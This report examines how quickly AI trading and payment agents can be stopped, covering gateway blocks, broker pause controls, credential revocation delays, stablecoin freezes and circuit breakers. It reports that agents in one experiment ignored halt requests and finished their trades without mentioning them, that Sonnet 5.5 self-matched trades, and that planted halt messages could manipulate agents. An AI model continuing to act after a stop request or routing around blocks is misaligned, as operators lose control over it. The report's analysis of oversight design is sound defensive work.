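Software that ends the agent's loop when it finds a halt message stopped the agent in all 120 runs, with no further actions. Without this change, agents on the same simulated task stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total. The perfect result follows from the design, since the software always ends the loop once it finds the message. The test shows that the code worked with six different models and did not stop any of 60 runs that had no halt message.

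Searching tool results for a halt message can still stop a trading agent too late. The software searches only when a tool returns a result, so a halt that arrives while the model is generating output goes undetected until the next result. If the next tool sends an order, the order may have left before the software detects the halt. It would be quicker to have the software check for a direct stop command before running any tool.

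With this method, anyone who can put the halt message into text the agent reads can also stop the agent. Munirathinam warns that a malicious server could use such signals to manipulate agents. A trading agent reads news and social media, so a rival could try to plant the message there just before a large price move. Accepting stop commands only through a separate, authenticated channel avoids this.

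A block at the order gateway is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the model reads or how its loop works. An exchange's kill switch can block orders if the firm's own gateway fails. Revoking the agent's credentials also stops it from placing new orders regardless of what the model does, but orders already at an exchange stay there.

None of the 15 papers that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. TradingAgents has risk managers that can overrule a trade, but they are also language models, and their debate adds to the delay. Seven of the 15 systems have public code, and none of the seven enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells after a set loss) outside the model. The paper on one of them, QuantAgent, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that are missing from its code.

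These are research prototypes, and none of the seven code releases can send an order to a broker. Someone who connects one to a real account has to write the code that sends orders, and a block on orders belongs in that same code. But a developer who assumes the original design can already halt trading may not add one.

Wang and Saxena simulated the effect of blocking orders from outside the model. They asked three current models how they would trade in various situations, then filled a simulated market with 400 agents that traded the same way. After a fake headline about an investigation, the agents sold and the price fell by about 9.6 percent on average. They also tested a rule that froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without needing a decision from a model or a person. With that rule, the price fell by 1.1 percent on average.

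The rule also caused false stops. In an hour without any shock, it froze the agents based on the DeepSeek model 0.6 times on average and those based on Gemini 2.4 times. Making the rule less sensitive reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. An operator who finds 2.4 needless halts an hour intolerable will loosen the rule or switch it off, so frequent false stops make the block less likely to be in place when the firm needs it.

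### Is there still a reason to ask?

TradeGauntlet compares instructions with order blocking as ways to prevent self-matches, a narrower problem than halting an agent. A self-match occurs when a market-making agent's order trades against another of its own. This gives other traders a false picture of demand, and surveillance systems look for it. Without any control, Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. With one sentence in its instructions reminding it of proper conduct, it did so in 2 of 30. It never did so when a gate outside the model checked each order and rejected any that would have caused a self-match.

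The reminder worked better than Munirathinam's halt messages, perhaps because the agent could obey it without abandoning the task. But it was not reliable, and with Haiku 5.5 it reduced useful trading without any detectable benefit. With the gate, Sonnet completed about 15 percent less of its market-making, mostly because the gate also limited how many prices Sonnet could quote at once.

Gates that allow some orders and reject others can have gaps. Nandi and colleagues point out that such a gate may reject one order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard trading unit) but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. A complete halt is easier to enforce because the gate can reject every new order without evaluating it.

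The best argument for asking an agent to stop, rather than blocking its orders at the gateway, is that the agent may have information the gateway lacks. An agent halfway through a hedge could finish it or tell the operator how much remains, whereas a block leaves the hedge incomplete. But if the agent keeps trading after the request, the operator can't tell whether it is completing a hedge or ignoring the request. In Munirathinam's experiment, the agents that carried on did not mention the halt until they had finished.

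A firm can do both if it blocks first. Once the gateway refuses new orders, the operator can ask the agent what it was doing and let through any trades that are still needed. The gateway should also give a clear reason for each rejection, or the model may mistake the rejections for a technical fault and look for another way to send the orders. TradeGauntlet's gates always let the agent cancel its own orders, which makes them less restrictive than CME's kill switch. A firm's gateway could do the same, although it should cancel the orders itself in case the agent doesn't.

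### AllPath, a deployed agent whose brake never tripped

Most tests of trading agents use past data or a simulated market. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 at live market prices, though with simulated money. Its language models talk with the operator and review the day's trading each night. They can propose changes to the strategies, but ordinary software watches prices and applies the strategies' rules.

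For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each change that the nightly review proposed. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically if they passed checks in code. An automatic breaker was supposed to limit the risk. If the account fell more than a set fraction below its peak, new changes would again need the operator's approval until the operator reset the breaker.

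The breaker takes away the agent's power to change its own strategies, but it is not designed to halt trading. It never tripped, so the handover to the operator is untested, and AllPath provides no measurement of halt latency.

It provides rare figures on how long a person takes to respond to an agent. During the first period, the operator approved four proposed changes and rejected two. The median decision took 8.8 hours, the quickest 11 minutes, and the slowest 80.7 hours, which included a weekend. After the approval step was removed, the same kind of change took effect within about two minutes.

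The six proposals were routine, most could wait until morning, and the operator was also the study's first author. The operator would presumably respond faster to an alarm about a runaway agent. But a breaker that returns decisions to a person depends on that person being available. If the alarm goes off while the operator is asleep, escalation can take hours, and the agent can keep trading in the meantime unless something blocks its orders. Without the approval step, the operator reviewed the agent's work much later. The agent added 19 trading rules, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days.

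One AllPath order left the system at 16:27 on a Monday, after the market had closed, and filled at 09:34 on Tuesday. The screen wrongly showed the submission time as the fill time. If the operator had paused the agent that evening and trusted the screen, the order would still have filled 17 hours after the agent sent it.

In another fault, a program that AllPath needed for option trades (options are contracts to buy or sell at a set price) disappeared from the computer. AllPath had already sold the related shares, but 18 attempts to close the options failed over two and a half hours. An operator who had ordered the agent to close everything would still have held half of the position during that time.

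In two other cases, the system's records were wrong. AllPath's software accepted a reply that had no order number, so it recorded five orders as submitted when the broker had not created them. Four strategies also went unmonitored for days with their stop-losses inactive, while every screen displayed them as normal. Zhang and Li report that the operator found both problems by hand. Operators therefore have to confirm a halt from the broker's list of open orders and fills, because the agent's journal may be wrong in the same way.

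### What retail brokers tell customers about pausing

Since 2026, ordinary investors have been able to let language-model agents trade in real brokerage accounts. In May, the US broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own outside agents, such as Claude or ChatGPT. In September, it began offering agents inside its own app to millions of customers, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Wang and Saxena put the number of agent accounts at more than 150,000 by September.

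At the launch in May, Robinhood (2026) told customers that they could disconnect an agent "with the tap of a button" and could "instantly disable" it. In the disclosures in the same announcement, it warned that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Both statements can be true, because Robinhood may be able to refuse a disconnected agent's next order at once, but the customer first has to notice a problem, and orders already sent may still fill.

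Under a pre-release version of Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent, pausing or disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel any order that Robinhood has already received. The terms for customers may differ. In this report's notation, the pause control determines t3, and t4 depends on which orders were outstanding. For an order to buy at the current price while the market is open, t4 may come a second or so after t3. A limit order far from the current price could fill days later, if it is the kind that stays open that long.

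The customer then has to cancel those orders separately. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available to an outside agent. They include one for placing an order and one for canceling an open order, but none for canceling all open orders at once. An agent with 20 open orders would have to cancel them one at a time, and finish before the customer disconnects it, because afterwards it can't reach the account. A customer who doesn't trust the agent to cancel its orders should disconnect it first and cancel them in the app.

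None of these documents gives a stopping time in seconds. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains how to connect an agent and what to do if the connection fails, but it has no procedure for an emergency stop.

Public, another US broker, also offers agents that can place orders. Its help page *Agents* tells customers that they can pause an agent "at any time", which refers to when they can give the command, not how soon it takes effect. If an agent does something unexpected, Public advises pausing it and reviewing its plan. Two agents that trade the same asset run independently, so a customer who pauses one should also check the other. The comparison site Finder, which earns money from featured companies, reports that every platform offers a one-tap disconnect. This makes the stop command quick to give but doesn't shorten the halt latency, which is measured from the tap.

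The brokers leave detection and escalation to the customer. Public requires the customer to "take immediate action to limit any losses", including by pausing the agent, and warns that nobody can reverse an executed trade. Robinhood sends a notification after each trade by an outside agent. Under its testing agreement, an automation (a task the agent repeats on a schedule) can run as often as every minute. If an automation spends $100 a minute in error and the customer sees the notifications an hour later, it will have spent $6,000. A pause that took a minute to work would add only $100.

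Robinhood lets the agent trade only in a dedicated account, one of two controls that matter more here than the speed of the button. The agent can't use money that the customer keeps elsewhere, which limits the loss, though a customer who trades with borrowed money can lose more than the deposit. The control doesn't limit the total amount traded, because the agent can buy and sell with the same money many times.

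The other control is trade approval. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a product page for the in-app agents, states that customers review each trade before the agent places it unless they turn this setting off. With approval on, a faulty agent can't trade while its owner is asleep. The same page lists agents that will research and trade continuously as "coming soon". Customers who want an agent to trade through the day without interrupting them have a reason to turn approval off, and they then depend on the pause button to stop it.

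### What lawmakers asked the SEC

Seven members of the US House of Representatives wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about these products on 23 June 2026 (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They noted that brokers' disclosures disclaim any control over or supervision of outside agents, and asked whether a customer's use of such an agent changes the broker's legal duties.

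That question affects who has to be able to stop the agent. If the broker keeps its full duty to supervise trading, it has a reason to watch for faulty agents and block them itself. If the duty passes to the customer, the halt has to wait for the customer, who may be at work or asleep. The letter also included a question about the duties of AI developers, who can stop a model from responding but can't cancel an order at a broker.

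Foster and Sherman also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended particular safeguards, such as approval procedures, transaction logs, and limits on funding, positions and order size. Most of these work before a trade and don't depend on anyone sending a stop command in time. Other questions were about agents that act on false information and agents that all trade the same way.

None of the 13 questions was about pause controls or how quickly they take effect. A broker should be able to calculate this delay from its logs by comparing the time of each pause with the times of the agent's last accepted order and last fill.

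## Stopping payments and blockchain transfers already under way

An owner can withdraw an agent's spending permission in a few seconds, but a payment the agent has already submitted may still go through. Some payments take days to complete, which can give the owner time to cancel them after the agent has stopped, but others are final almost immediately.

### From mandate to settlement

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a printer for up to $200, and the agent finds one for $180. A card payment then goes through five stages.

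| Stage | What happens | What can still stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The customer signs a permission to spend up to $200 on a printer | The customer revokes the mandate |
| Credential | A payment company gives the agent a token that stands in for the card | The payment company cancels the token |
| Authorisation | The card issuer approves the $180 and reserves it | The seller releases the reservation |
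| Clearing | The seller submits the approved payment for collection | Usually nothing, but the seller can refund it |
| Settlement | The money moves between the banks | Nothing; the customer needs a refund or has to dispute the charge |

Revoking the mandate or cancelling the token stops a payment only if the notice arrives before the issuer approves it. After that, it blocks the agent's next purchase but not the one already approved.

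For card payments, the card issuer is the enforcement point. After it starts refusing the agent's payments (t3), the drain continues until the last approved payment settles (t4), which can take days. A long drain is less dangerous here than in trading, because an approved card payment has a fixed amount and the customer can use the time to ask the seller to cancel it. An instant bank transfer may settle within seconds, and so may a payment in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The halt latency is then shorter, but the customer is worse off because there is less time to ask for a cancellation.

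In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) argue that kill switches have to act before settlement because errors may be impossible to reverse afterwards. They add that kill switches in trading rely on regulated intermediaries and central control. Both may be absent when an agent pays through several platforms.

They also describe the technical standards that companies are developing for these payments. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) connects a buyer, the buyer's agent and a business. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties each payment to a signed mandate that sets its limits. A third standard, x402, lets a web service ask for payment as part of an ordinary web request. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), notes from a June meeting, names a fourth, MPP.

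Few people seem to use these payment protocols yet, so there has been little real traffic in which anyone could time a halt. According to the roundtable notes, x402 had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but its volume had since fallen sharply, and OpenAI had withdrawn its pilot of instant checkout in ChatGPT, which used ACP.

Davidovic and Tourpe list revocation among the functions that AP2 and older web standards serve, but don't say how long it takes. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes AP2 mandates as signed tokens with an explicit expiry time. Expiry stops the agent without a command, so a mandate that lasts an hour limits the damage even if the customer never notices the fault. A mandate for a monthly subscription has to last much longer.

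### Cancelled in one place, valid in another

Cancelling a payment in one system may leave it valid in another, a problem much older than AI agents. *ActWithin* (2026) gives the example of CheckIssuing, a service that sends cheques for its customers. After the service cancels a cheque, the recipient can still deposit it unless the bank places a separate stop. In an audit of the City University of New York, the state comptroller found a duplicate payment of $544 that the university never recovered. Someone had cashed the original cheque before the stop was in place.

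*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, under common law, a customer who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to a seller who deals with it in good faith, unaware that its authority has been revoked. The customer may therefore owe the money even if the card issuer blocks the payment. The paper proposes contracts that require the seller to check the agent's authority in a shared register, which would make it hard for the seller to claim ignorance. Until such registers are common, the customer should tell both the seller and the payment company about the revocation.

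### How long a revoked token remains valid

A service can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the company that issued it, which makes payments fast. But revoking the token doesn't change it, so the service needs another way to detect that it has been revoked.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two solutions. The issuer can make tokens that expire after, say, five minutes and refuse to renew them after a revocation. If the customer revokes at a random moment, the agent's current token has two and a half minutes left on average and five at most. Alternatively, the service can check each token with the issuer before accepting it. This almost eliminates the wait, but it makes every payment slower and dependent on the issuer's computers. The paper describes these drawbacks as acceptable in most cases.

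*Mandato* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each enforcement point keeps its own copy of the revocation list and refuses all payments if the copy is too old. With a limit of 30 seconds, a revoked agent could keep paying for about 30 seconds at most. But if the list's publisher went offline for a minute, every agent would stop, including those working properly. A ten-minute limit would avoid such outages but could let a revoked agent keep paying for up to about ten minutes.

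Revocation can take longer when agents delegate to other agents. A travel agent program might let a flight agent and a hotel agent spend part of its budget. If three levels of agents each renew five-minute tokens on their own schedule, and a token can outlive the one it came from, the lowest agent could keep paying for almost 15 minutes. Checking the whole chain at every payment avoids this, but the check takes longer with each added level.

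### Deleted keys that still worked

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon, who works for the security company Aikido, measured how long Google API keys kept working after deletion. An API key is a common type of credential, a secret code that a program sends with each request to prove its identity. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had worked for several minutes.

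| Credential | How long it worked after deletion |
|---|---|
| Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16 |
| Newer type of key for Google's Gemini models | About 1 minute |
| Google service-account key | About 5 seconds |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key | 4 seconds |

The AWS figure comes from researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that four seconds was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted key. A program that does this keeps its access after the old key stops working, so an agent's credentials should never allow it to create new ones.

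The deletion reached Google's servers at different times. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests still worked in one trial and 5 percent in another. An operator who tests a deleted key once and is refused may conclude that the agent has lost access, even though the agent can retry and reach a server that still accepts the key. Leon recommends treating deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching for further use of the key.

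Google tells users on its deletion screen that a deleted key can no longer make requests. It closed Leon's report as "won't fix" and, as Leon understands it, regards the delay as a known property of the system. The size of Google's network doesn't explain a delay of 23 minutes, because Google's service-account keys stop working in about five seconds. Spreading a change across thousands of servers does take some time. AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* warns that changes to its encryption-key service usually take less than a few seconds to spread but can take several minutes.

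These keys open cloud services, so deleting one might cut an agent off from its language model or data while its payment token remained valid. The measurements therefore don't show how quickly a card issuer can block an agent, but they show how much the type of credential can affect the delay. If a payment credential behaved the same way, an agent spending $100 a minute in error would spend about $1,600 during Google's median delay and about $8 in five seconds.

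### Tether's two-step freeze

On a public blockchain, anyone can see when a stop command went out and when it took effect. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, adding transactions in groups called blocks. Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, and can freeze any address (the equivalent of an account) so that its owner can't move the USDT in it.

Tether has needed more than one keyholder to freeze an address. One keyholder proposes the freeze in a blockchain transaction, and it takes effect only when a later transaction confirms and executes it. Until then, the address's owner can see the proposal and move the money.

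In one case on the Tron blockchain, a freeze submitted at 11:10:12 took effect at 11:54:51, according to Digital Money Box's *Tether Delay Let $78M in Illicit Funds Slip Through, Report Finds*. Most of those 44 minutes and 39 seconds count as escalation, because a command that needs several signatures isn't complete until the last one arrives.

*Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* (2025), by the crypto-tracing company AMLBot, found that wallet owners had moved more than $78 million during such gaps. Newsio's *Tether blacklist delay allowed 78m in illicit USDT transfers* (2025) divides this into $28.5 million on Ethereum and $49.6 million on Tron. About 5 percent of the wallets on Tron (170 of 3,480) used the gap. Tether said it was refining the process to remove any advantage for criminals.

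Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, studied freezes on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They found 116 episodes in which owners moved money between the two steps, for a total of $73.7 million, and a median delay of 5.3 hours. Their Ethereum total is more than twice AMLBot's, although their data run less than four months longer, so the two studies probably counted different transfers. Both totals are small compared with the $1.4 billion of USDT frozen in Wu and colleagues' sample.

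The wait for the second signature also explains only a small part of the money moved out before a freeze. Wu and colleagues count about $1.55 billion that owners of USDT addresses moved between roughly one day and 88 days before a freeze, although some of that may have been ordinary business. USDC, a rival stablecoin, needs only one transaction for a freeze, yet 18.7 percent of its frozen addresses were already empty, compared with 7.3 percent for USDT. The USDC sample has only 123 addresses, but the comparison suggests that a faster second signature would not have caught most of the missing money, because its owners had moved it before Tether proposed a freeze.

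Wu and colleagues found only nine transfers that escaped in the last four minutes before a freeze, but their median value was $3.8 million, compared with less than $70,000 for earlier USDT transfers.

### When the freeze waits in line

Even a fully signed freeze must wait to be included in a block. The computers that assemble blocks generally favour transactions with higher fees, and they treat a freeze like any other transaction. In one case, Tether's freeze had been waiting for 22 minutes when the address's owner sent a transfer of 100,000 USDT with a higher fee. The transfer went through within ten seconds. The freeze waited for more than three hours because its fixed fee was too low.

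Another eight USDT freezes failed between October 2021 and February 2024 because the sender set the limit on computing work too low for them to finish. The propagation stage on a blockchain therefore depends partly on how much the operator will pay and on whether someone has tested the command. Both sides have also started sending transactions through private channels, which hide them from the other side until they are in a block.

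The owners in these cases were trying to escape the freeze. A merely faulty agent wouldn't look for freeze proposals or outbid them, so a 44-minute delay would cost whatever the agent normally spends in 44 minutes. But an attacker who controlled the agent could empty the address as soon as the proposal appeared.

### The Balancer exploit

Balancer is an exchange that runs as software on several blockchains. Customers deposit tokens in shared pools. On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited the way some pools rounded numbers down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) explain that the attacker first reduced a pool's balances to amounts so small that rounding mattered, then made many small swaps in a single batch. In one swap of 17 units, rounding removed the whole price adjustment. The attacker was a person using software, not a faulty agent, but the timing of the response is unusually well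 recorded.

| Point | Event | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | The attack begins | About 07:40 |
| t1 | Hypernative, a monitoring company, detects it | 07:46 |
| t2 | Emergency controls start for version 6 pools | 08:06 |
| t3 | The version 6 pools that Balancer could pause stop trading | 08:07 |
| No t3 | Many version 5 pools have no working pause | – |

The start time comes from Brener and colleagues, the alert time from Balancer's preliminary incident report as summarised by MEXC (2025), and the two pause times from Crypto Radar News (2025). Detection took about six minutes, escalation 20 minutes and propagation one minute.

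It is unclear why escalation took 20 minutes. Crypto Radar News attributes the pause to Hypernative's automated systems, but Elem and Talmon (2026) write in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* that Balancer's team triggered it after Hypernative detected the attack. A rule that responded to the first alert should have triggered the pause within seconds. Perhaps a person had to approve it, or the rule required stronger evidence.

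Nobody could pause the older pools to protect them. Balancer had designed them so that the power to pause ended after a fixed period, which assured customers that no one could interfere with their money later. FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after 120 million Balancer hack* (2025) quotes a Balancer statement that many pools had been running for years and "were outside the pause window".

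CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* estimates the losses at about $113 million at Balancer and $16 million at two exchanges that had copied its software. The amount a working pause would have saved is harder to estimate. Check Point Research's *How an attacker drained 128m from Balancer through rounding error exploitation* reports that the attacker took $128.64 million in under 30 minutes. If so, a pause at 08:07 would have come near the end of the theft, while one at 07:46 might have saved most of the money. But Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported at 10:12 that money was still leaving, and BlockSec found that the lack of a pause let other attackers copy the method.

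When a pool could not be paused, the remaining options were drastic or slow. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, the operators of Berachain, one of the affected blockchains, halted the entire chain about two hours after the attack began. This stopped all transactions, including those unrelated to Balancer. Elsewhere, Balancer and the security company Certora withdrew about $4.1 million from vulnerable pools before attackers could reach it. On Ethereum, this rescue came about 67,400 blocks, or roughly nine days, after the first attack, based on the blocks listed in *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks* by Xeonus and 0xDanko.

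### How many people should it take to stop a payment?

If one person can freeze an account, a thief who steals that person's key can freeze it too, and so can a dishonest employee. Requiring several signatures prevents this but lengthens escalation, because the stop has to wait for the last required signature. Suppose five keyholders would respond to an alarm after 2, 5, 15, 60 and 480 minutes. Escalation takes 2 minutes if any one of them can stop the agent, 15 minutes if three have to sign, and 480 minutes if all five do.

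A wrong freeze can be expensive, and a customer whose address Tether freezes by mistake can't count on a quick correction. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether froze more than $2.24 billion in a recent 12-month period and that only 3.6 percent of frozen addresses have ever been released. The low share may mean that nearly all the freezes were justified, or that owners find them hard to challenge.

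Elem and Talmon compared 52 incidents in which blockchain projects used emergency powers.

| Who could act | Incidents | Typical time to contain | Contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of a set of keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote of members | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The times start at the alert, so they exclude detection. The groups handled different problems, so the last column does not show that slow decisions work better. Votes mostly recovered money that someone else had already frozen, and five votes are too few to support a general rule.

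Elem and Talmon express the trade-off as an expected cost. With one type of incident, their formula becomes:

Expected cost = C + p × (T × d + B)

C is the cost of giving anyone this power, including the risk of abuse, and p is the chance of an incident. T is the time needed to contain the incident, d is the damage per minute, and B is the disruption caused by the stop. Suppose an incident has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and causes $1 million of damage a minute. A committee that takes 75 minutes to contain it instead of 30 adds 0.1 × 45 × $1 million, or $4.5 million, to the expected cost each year. The slower committee is worth having only if it reduces the cost of abuse by more than that.

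The formula assumes that damage continues at the same rate, but an attacker eventually runs out of money to take. If a pool holds $20 million and loses $1 million a minute, it is empty after 20 minutes. Both the committee and the keyholders would be too late, so replacing one with the other would save no money.

### Stopping sooner without giving one person full control

A project can make it easier to stop transfers than to freeze money permanently. Liqwid, a lending service, gave its core team a kill switch that needs one signature and is meant to work within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate group can also pause the service but needs several signatures. If one signature allows only a short pause, a thief with a stolen key can interrupt the service but can't destroy anyone's money. The pause has to end automatically unless others confirm it, and the same key must not be able to renew it indefinitely.

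Keyholders can also sign a pause in advance and leave it with whoever is on duty. This removes the wait for signatures, but it gives the person on duty as much power to pause as someone with a single-signature switch. Signing in advance works for pausing a known pool or agent, but not for freezing a thief's address, because the keyholders don't know that address when they sign. A signed transaction with a fixed fee may also get stuck, as Tether's did.

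An automatic trigger needs no signatures, but Davidovic and Tourpe warn that attackers could shut down a payment system by setting off a badly designed one. They recommend graduated responses that affect as little of the system as possible. For example, a trigger could block an agent's payments to new recipients but still let it pay the electricity bill.

Another approach is to check each transaction before it takes effect. Elem and Talmon describe Phylax's Credible Layer, in which a project specifies conditions that must never occur. The computer that orders transactions simulates each one and drops any that would cause such a condition. The blockchain Linea adopted the system in January 2026. Like Citigroup's hard blocks, this check has no halt latency, but it catches only what the project anticipated. Balancer's programmers had written that they expected the effect of rounding to be minimal,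 so they might not have written a condition to catch it.

A system can also delay every payment. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent has submitted a $50,000 trade that can't execute for 64 blocks. The owner revokes the agent's permission five blocks later, and the revocation becomes final 20 blocks after that, at block 25, before the trade can execute. If the owner had waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final at block 70, probably too late to stop the trade.

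At Ethereum's rate of one block every 12 seconds, 64 blocks take about 13 minutes, and the owner has less than nine minutes of that to notice the problem and act. Keyholders in the incidents Elem and Talmon studied took a median of 30 minutes, so at least half would have missed that deadline. A longer wait would give them more time but would also delay every legitimate payment, which may be acceptable for monthly wages but not for an agent buying a ticket that is about to sell out.

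### Limiting what the agent can spend

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody stops the agent. If an agent spends $100 a minute in error and its credential stays valid for 23 minutes, it spends $2,300. With a daily cap of $500, the issuer refuses further payments once the agent has spent $500.

A $500 daily cap can allow a larger total loss because it renews. If the fault begins at 23:50 and the cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $1,000 in a few minutes. If the owner is away for a week, it can spend $500 each day. A cap on each payment is weaker still, because an agent limited to $50 at a time can make a thousand payments.

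The enforcement point has to count each payment when approving it. If it waited for settlement, an agent could send a hundred payments before the first one counted. It also has to keep a single total for all the agent's credentials. Two servers that each allow $500 and compare totals only once a minute could together approve $1,000, because of the same propagation delay that slows a revocation.

Davidovic and Tourpe describe digital wallets that can enforce such limits themselves and can also restrict how often an agent pays and whom it can pay. A list of approved recipients makes a refund more likely, since a regular supplier has more reason than a stranger to return a mistaken payment.

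A strict cap sometimes blocks a payment the customer would have wanted. Participants in the June roundtable discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. Some sellers might let such a purchase through, so a customer who wants the limit to hold needs the wallet or card issuer to enforce it. A limit enforced this way works without anyone watching, which is usually worth the occasional loss of a good purchase.

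Caps help less when an agent's normal payments are large. A company's payment agent may need to send $5 million to a supplier on an ordinary day, and a cap high enough to allow that also allows a $5 million mistake. Separate caps for each recipient reduce the problem, and the company can require a person to approve anything above a certain amount. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that waiting for approval can leave a company or bank short of cash if other payments depend on the delayed one. For payments of this size, the company still needs a fast way to stop the agent and needs to know how long it has before each type of payment becomes final.

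## Market-wide halts, from the 2010 flash crash to proposals for AI agents

An exchange enforces a market-wide halt by no longer matching buyers with sellers, usually because a price has moved too far too quickly. Nobody has to find the faulty agent first, because everyone trading that stock or contract is stopped together, including traders who have done nothing wrong. Resting orders usually stay in place during the halt and can fill when trading restarts, whereas an exchange's kill switch for one firm cancels most of that firm's resting orders.

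### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, an episode now known as the flash crash. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published their findings that September, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, reprints their executive summary. The fall began in the E-mini, a CME futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

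A fund manager used a conventional algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, fast trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, so volume rose without much new demand, and the algorithm sold faster. The staff warned in its lessons from the day, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity in a volatile market.

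| Time (New York, p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41–2:45 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule at CME pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices stabilise and then rise |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |

Just before the five-second pause, the resting orders to buy E-minis were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

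The pause did not stop the algorithm whose selling had set off the fall. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000, worth about $2.2 billion, in the next six minutes, as the market recovered. Its selling rate rose from 45 contracts a second during the fall to roughly 110 during the recovery.

This suggests that a very short pause can help when prices are falling mainly because buyers have temporarily withdrawn. But one event can't show that the pause caused the recovery. Prices had already fallen by about 5 percent, which may have been enough to attract buyers without a pause, and no second E-mini market kept trading for comparison. One event also can't show whether a one-second pause would have been enough or a thirty-second pause would have worked better.

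### When every firm stops on its own

The five-second pause covered the E-mini but not the shares in the index. At about 2:45 buyers also began to disappear from the market for individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices had moved past limits the firms had set, and staff wanted to check what was happening before resuming trading.

Each of those pauses was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they removed many buyers while other people's sell orders were still arriving, and some shares traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

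A market-wide halt avoids this problem because it stops buyers and sellers at the same moment. This difference could matter a great deal for AI agents. If thousands of agents had their own automatic breakers set to similar limits, a sharp fall could switch off most of the agents that would otherwise have bought. The fall would then get worse even though every breaker had worked correctly.

### How exchanges pause trading now

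Stop Logic, the CME rule that paused the E-mini, applies when a chain of stop orders would move the contract's price beyond a set range. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, or to buy if it rises to one. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

CME has since added Velocity Logic, which temporarily stops matching orders in a contract if its price rises or falls by more than a set amount within a short period, whatever the cause. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, so a firm can withdraw a faulty agent's orders, but the agent can also keep sending new ones.

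Velocity Logic triggered repeatedly on 9 April 2025, the day the US government suspended most of its new tariffs and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5 percent. Traders had good reasons to buy quickly, but a rule that measures only price can't distinguish a response to real news from a fault. Mistaking one for the other matters less for a pause of seconds, which ends by itself, than for a kill switch that stays on until someone lifts it.

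In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule requiring every US stock exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent in five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Limits that move with each stock's recent price have since replaced that rule. US exchanges also halt all share trading for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, unless the fall comes late in the day.

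### What the Bank of England is studying

On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility of similar controls for AI agents. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) describes joint experiments by the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The researchers simulate markets to find out which design features make AI agents herd, that is, all buy or sell together.

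Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to restrict or halt everyone's trading if a meltdown resulted from faulty AI models. The speech does not specify what would trigger a halt, how long it would last or who would order it. It lists two other possible remedies for study: making markets resilient enough to withstand the agents, and building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

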